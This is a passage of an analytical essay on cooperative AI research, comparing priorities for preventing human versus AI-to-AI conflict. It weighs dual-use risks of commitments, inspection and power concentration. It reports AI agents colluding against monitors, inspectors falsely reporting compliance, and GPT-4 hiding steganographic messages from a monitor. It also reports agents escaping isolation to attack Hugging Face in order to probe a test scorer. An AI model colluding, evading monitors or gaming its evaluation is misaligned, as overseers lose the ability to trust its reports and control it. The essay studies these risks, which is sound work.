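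The list from July 2025 is more varied. The Harvard project on humanitarian negotiation was the largest of the five grants. The Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 to study how models acquire goals such as spite. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received 373,000 Swedish kronor, roughly $40,000, to examine how interactions between AI agents might threaten international security and to raise the subject with diplomats. A researcher at Uppsala University received 639,830 kronor to measure AI systems' ability to coerce. That project fits both rationales, because a government could use a coercive AI system against people, and an AI system could use the same abilities against another AI system.

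A new fund is much larger than any of these grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $1 million per project for research on the safety of large groups of AI agents that belong to different people and firms. ARIA is a British government research agency. The four research areas are realistic test environments, the behaviour of networks of agents, systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and methods of oversight. None covers advising leaders or mediating between governments. The fund therefore favours research on problems between AI agents, mostly everyday ones that markets and online services may soon face, and puts less emphasis on the deliberate creation of suffering.

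The 2025 report that Hammond and colleagues wrote for the foundation serves as an agenda for both rationales because it sorts dangers by how they arise rather than by who is fighting. Besides conflict, it covers miscoordination, in which agents want the same thing but fail to work together, and collusion, in which they cooperate when people don't want them to. The report lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, commitment problems and feedback loops.

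Its discussion of conflict covers military uses of AI, coercion and extortion. The research it proposes on commitment includes keeping humans in the loop, limiting what agents can commit to, and monitoring that protects private information. Someone worried about either a flash war or threats being carried out could support all three.

The two rationales might still lead to different funding priorities. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act on their own to have a competitive advantage over those that wait for people. If so, no army or company will want to be the only one that keeps humans in the loop. The human-conflict rationale then favours agreements that make everyone accept the delay, while the AI-conflict rationale favours making agents that can bargain safely without waiting for people.

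### Comparing the priorities

The author inferred the ratings in the table from the premises of each rationale. They are estimates of how directly a research area addresses the danger, and do not account for how easy the work is or how many people already do it. They differ in purpose from the 2022 importance ratings, which scored cooperative AI as a single area.

| Research area | Human-conflict rationale | AI-conflict rationale |
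|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and advice for leaders | High: corrects misjudgements that can start wars | Low: helps mainly while people still make the decisions |
| AI-assisted mediation | Medium: finds missed deals, but can't stop a side that prefers an ultimatum | Medium: gives AI systems a fallback if they accept the same mediator |
| Verification of agreements | High: makes promises of restraint easier to believe | High: lets AI systems check each other's commitments |
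| Limits on automated escalation | High: gives people time to catch false alarms | Medium: delays a fight, but leaves incompatible demands in place |
| Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements | Low: most versions need binding commitments that governments lack | High: reduce the harm when bargaining fails |
| Conditional commitments between AI agents | Medium: useful if governments let AI systems negotiate for them | High: allow cooperation without a higher authority |
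| Removing spite and other malicious traits | Low: human leaders would keep their own motives | High: could prevent the worst outcomes even if alignment fails |
| Shared bargaining standards among developers | Low: most disputes between states don't depend on them | High: prevent clashes between different ideas of fairness |
| Tests of how AI agents threaten and negotiate | Medium: show which systems are unsafe as advisers or negotiators | High: reveal dangerous behaviour before agents meet real rivals |

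## Where research that serves one aim can harm the other

The ratings in the table count only the good that each kind of research could do, but the same research can also do harm. A method that helps two governments keep a treaty might also help an AI system make a threat. Reducing the number of AI systems that could fight each other might make governments more desperate to own one. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that many of the skills agents need for cooperation are also useful for coercion, and that a group that cooperates well can do so at the expense of outsiders, as criminals do when they use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to trade with one another.

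### Promises and threats

A device that enforced promises of restraint would have prevented the war in the power-shift example. But an AI system could use the same device to commit itself to carrying out a threat. Research that simply makes commitments stronger therefore serves the aim of reducing human conflict but can harm the aim of preventing conflict between AI systems.

Even a believable promise can help an extortionist. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Suppose the files are worth 100 to the victim, who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the hacker will unlock them once paid. The victim will pay at most 30. A hacker who could prove they would unlock the files could charge nearly 100, so more people would take up hacking.

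Stronger commitments can also make human conflict worse. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. The threat was believable partly because people would have had little chance to stop the launch. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives governments a reason to hand them to AI. Doing so would remove the officers who, in the earlier example, recognised 99 out of 100 false alarms.

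Keeping a person in the loop may not be enough either. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments several parties make together, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one party makes alone. This is plausible because few victims would sign a contract that threatened them. But a blackmailer could sign a contract with an accomplice, promising to pay a ruinous penalty if the blackmailer failed to carry out the threat. A device for making joint commitments would therefore also have to refuse terms that harm outsiders, as courts do.

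Hammond and colleagues recommend research on commitments that agents can renegotiate. One version would let the parties cancel a commitment if everyone it affects agrees. A treaty that binds a rising state to a promise made to a declining one would survive this rule, since the declining state would have no reason to release the rising state. Many threats would be cancelled, however. If carrying out a threat would leave the threatener 10 units worse off and the target 1,000 units worse off, both would rather cancel it once the target has refused to give in. The threatener could still demand something in return for its consent, so the rule would do more to stop threats from being carried out than to prevent extortion.

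A complete ban on one-sided commitments would go too far, because some of them protect people. A government that binds itself never to pay kidnappers may lose some hostages, but it gives kidnappers less reason to take any.

### Inspection and disclosure

Inspection can keep two AI systems from making incompatible commitments, but it also makes committing first more rewarding. Suppose one system tries to commit first in 10 per cent of disputes, and the other notices in time only half the time. If it notices, it backs down. If it doesn't, it makes an incompatible demand and they clash, so 5 per cent of disputes end in a clash. Better inspection might raise the chance of noticing to 95 per cent but lead systems to try to commit first in 60 per cent of disputes. Clashes would then fall to 3 per cent of disputes, but the share in which one side forced the other to back down would rise from 5 to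 57 per cent. Even if some system tried to commit first in every dispute, the clash rate would only return to 5 per cent.

Someone worried about war between AI systems should probably accept more concessions in exchange for fewer clashes, since clashes destroy value and concessions mostly transfer it. The trade would be worse if easy victories encouraged systems to make more extreme threats.

One way to inspect an AI system is to run a copy of it and see what it does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Kovařík and colleagues that such simulations can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible. For example, a system might test thousands of demands on a copy of its rival and then make the largest demand the copy accepted.

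Governments gain more clearly from transparency, because inspections can make a promise of restraint believable. But they can also lose by revealing too much, and a well-meaning AI adviser might make this worse. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system learns whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the system has good reason to prove it, because doing so will deter the attacker. The attacker can therefore infer from the system's silence that the defender is weak.

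To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without the AI system, the attacker can't tell whether the defender is strong, and settles for a minor attack in which the defender loses 2. With the system, a strong defender loses nothing, but a weak one suffers a major attack and loses 10. The defender's average loss rises from 2 to 5, even though the system had good information and good intentions. The original outcome returns if the system can commit beforehand to saying nothing. Without that commitment, nobody will believe that it would stay silent about a strong defender.

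Inspectors can avoid some of this harm by revealing less. Hammond and colleagues describe a proposal by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which an agent discloses private information only with a guarantee that doing so won't leave it worse off. They also note that an AI system, unlike a person, could commit to erasing what it has learned. An AI inspector could therefore report only whether a site complied with a treaty and delete everything else it had seen. This design would serve both aims, because it would make promises easier to check without giving a rival a map of targets or a copy of a negotiator to practise on.

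### One dominant power

Having fewer powerful AI systems means fewer pairs that could fight. Ten independent systems form 45 pairs, while three form only 3. If each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic conflict, the total risk is about 4.4 per cent with ten systems, 0.3 per cent with three, and zero with one.

But the prospect of a single winner makes the race more dangerous for people. In the earlier example of a treaty against racing, when the prize for racing alone was bigger, inspectors had to catch a much larger share of secret projects. Concentration may therefore reduce the risk of conflict between AI systems once one side has won, but until then the prospect of it raises the risk of conflict between people.

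Patell and Guest argue that even if AI could never give the United States overwhelming power, adversaries who believed that it could might attack to prevent it, or develop their own AI more recklessly to keep up. Leaving AI development to private companies may not reassure them. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the game of Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

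Hendrycks also saw a safety reason to spread power among several AI agents: one failure would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each system has an independent 5 per cent chance of turning against people. If one system dominates, the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If there are five equally powerful systems and it takes three to overpower the others, the risk is about 0.1 per cent. But if any of the five could cause a catastrophe alone, for instance by releasing an engineered virus, the risk is about 23 per cent. The case for spreading power depends on which situation is more realistic and on the systems failing independently, which is doubtful if developers train them in similar ways or if they can recruit one another.

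A possible compromise is for several governments to build and control a powerful system together. Fewer AI systems would then bargain with one another, and no single country would be the winner. The governments would still need a way to stop any one of them from seizing the system, and they might fight over it if they couldn't find one.

Another is for the leading country to give up the most threatening uses of its lead. Patell and Guest call such steps "foreclosure guarantees" if they make it very difficult or impossible for that country to crush its adversaries. The idea has a partial precedent, since the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war against the Soviet Union. But the guarantees that might work best depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

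### Cooperation against people

Skill at cooperating serves the AI-conflict aim by helping AI systems reach agreements that avoid conflict with each other. Some of these agreements could still be bad for people. If two systems divided the world's computing power between them, for instance, people might lose control of both. The same skill can harm the human-conflict aim if governments rely on AI systems to monitor rival governments. For example, two rival states might each use an AI inspector to monitor a treaty. If the inspectors agreed to report compliance whatever they found, neither state would know what the other was building.

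Many methods for keeping AI safe also rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other. Suppose three AI reviewers each catch 80 per cent of another system's harmful actions. Together they miss only 0.8 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but they let every harmful action through if they cooperate with that system.

Software can learn to collude without anyone intending it. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that these algorithms raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high.

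*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to understand the automated scorer of the test they were taking. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

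Experiments suggest that many language models tend to coordinate privately, though not always harmfully. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a shared task and let two of them talk in secret. Most of the nineteen models they tested colluded to some extent without being told to. But in one example, an agent only told its partner which classroom job it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. Agents also often planned to collude but didn't, so a monitor that only read their messages would raise many false alarms.

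Nakamura and colleagues count a group's behaviour as collusion if it makes the shared task go worse than it otherwise would. This test is sensible for a team with one assigned goal, but much harder to apply to AI systems that represent rival states or companies, because their principals disagree about what a good outcome would be.

### Teaching agents to help strangers

In a 2022 post, Hendrycks proposed that researchers avoid methods that help collusion as much as cooperation, and instead give agents broad dispositions, such as a willingness to help strangers. The reasoning is that cooperation can extend to a large group that anyone can join, while collusion usually takes place within a particular group and depends on secrecy. Such a disposition should therefore help cooperation without helping colluders much. The post also includes the criticism that cooperation is "too closely linked to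 collusion to be worth pursuing".

The criticism has some merit, because an agent disposed to help strangers may help a stranger cheat. A collusive group can also welcome every agent it meets while excluding the people it works against. The safety of the disposition depends on whether the agent also takes those people's interests into account.

Honesty is probably a better sign than generosity that agents are cooperating rather than colluding, because agents working against their overseers usually have something to hide. Hendrycks recommended research on honest AI partly for this reason. But keeping agents honest may require technical measures. In an experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text from an equally capable monitor 26 per cent of the time, while the much weaker GPT-2 showed no such ability. Rewording each message before passing it on might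 destroy the hidden content, although some hidden patterns survive.

Abandoning research on cooperation wouldn't remove the danger, because the pricing algorithms learned to collude without help from the field. The criticism is a better argument for being selective about which research to do. It applies most to training a fixed team of agents to work together better, and least to work on honesty towards outsiders.

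### Making AI more capable

Cooperation research can also speed up AI development in general. Hendrycks warned that some approaches would make agents better at cooperative games simply by making them better at games. An agent that plans further ahead may cooperate more, but it will also be better at most other things. Making agents more inclined to cooperate is less likely to have this effect.

The problem may be worse for forecasting systems, one of the main remedies for human conflict. They could correct the misjudgements that start wars, but prediction is so close to general intelligence that a better forecaster may also be a more capable AI system. Research meant to calm rival governments could then speed up the race between them. Hendrycks considered the area tentative for this reason and wanted researchers to stop any work that seemed to advance general abilities. However, companies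 already have strong commercial reasons to improve forecasting, so a small safety field probably adds little to that progress.

The Cooperative AI Foundation tries to deal with all these side effects through what it calls differential progress. It wants to support research on abilities that make people better off in many settings, so that these advance faster than abilities that are equally useful for deception or coercion. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the foundation's introductory course, compares this to inventing seat belts before fast cars.

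The unit treats nearly every ability to influence others as dual-use, able to do good or harm. An agent that understands what others think can find a deal they would like, or manipulate them. An agent that can punish others can uphold a fair rule or enforce an unfair demand. Such abilities would be especially dangerous in a misaligned system, so the unit advises great care in advancing them until researchers are confident they can solve alignment.

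It also acknowledges that there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion, and no settled answer to what differential progress would mean in practice. Researchers are supposed to consider the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and to ask safety-minded colleagues for advice. This is reasonable for a young field, but it relies on the judgement of people whose careers may benefit from going ahead. Better measurements would help, and the Uppsala University project on coercion, funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, aims to estimate the risks at different levels of coercive ability.

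The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 call for proposals also gave lower priority to work on agents that all share the same goal, because the foundation thinks the most important failures occur between agents with different goals. This steers money away from research on pure teamwork, which colluding agents would find particularly useful, so it may unintentionally help prevent collusion.

### Work that helps either way

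A natural reply to these worries is that most work on preventing conflict is still good on either rationale. Dafoe and colleagues offer a version of this reply when they hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to leave people better off overall. Those who cooperate benefit by definition. Gains in coercive skill may cancel out if everyone makes them. Larger cooperative groups also seem to have done better in history than small predatory ones.

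The chess comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because equal gains in ability don't always cancel out. In the earlier game of Chicken, giving both drivers the same chance to throw out the steering wheel gave neither an advantage but roughly doubled the risk of a crash. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the argument works best when coercion only transfers wealth without destroying anything. They think deterrence often restrains destructive abilities too, as it has with nuclear weapons. But deterrence is less reassuring if AI systems can make threats that nobody can call off.

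The reply is strongest for research that would be safe even if the least trustworthy party used it. A blackmailer would gain much from an unbreakable commitment device but little from an inspection method that reveals only whether a site has complied with a treaty. Tests that show whether an agent makes threats are also hard to misuse, as long as developers don't use them to select for agents that threaten well. A fallback that takes effect only if both sides have accepted it, as in some safe Pareto improvements, gives neither side a new way to hurt the other, although it could still encourage bolder demands.

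Some other work serves one aim without harming the other. Removing spite from AI systems would do little to stop a human leader from starting a war, but it wouldn't make the war more likely. Removing spite could help prevent war if governments let AI systems negotiate for them, since a spiteful negotiator could cause a war over a dispute that both governments wanted to settle.
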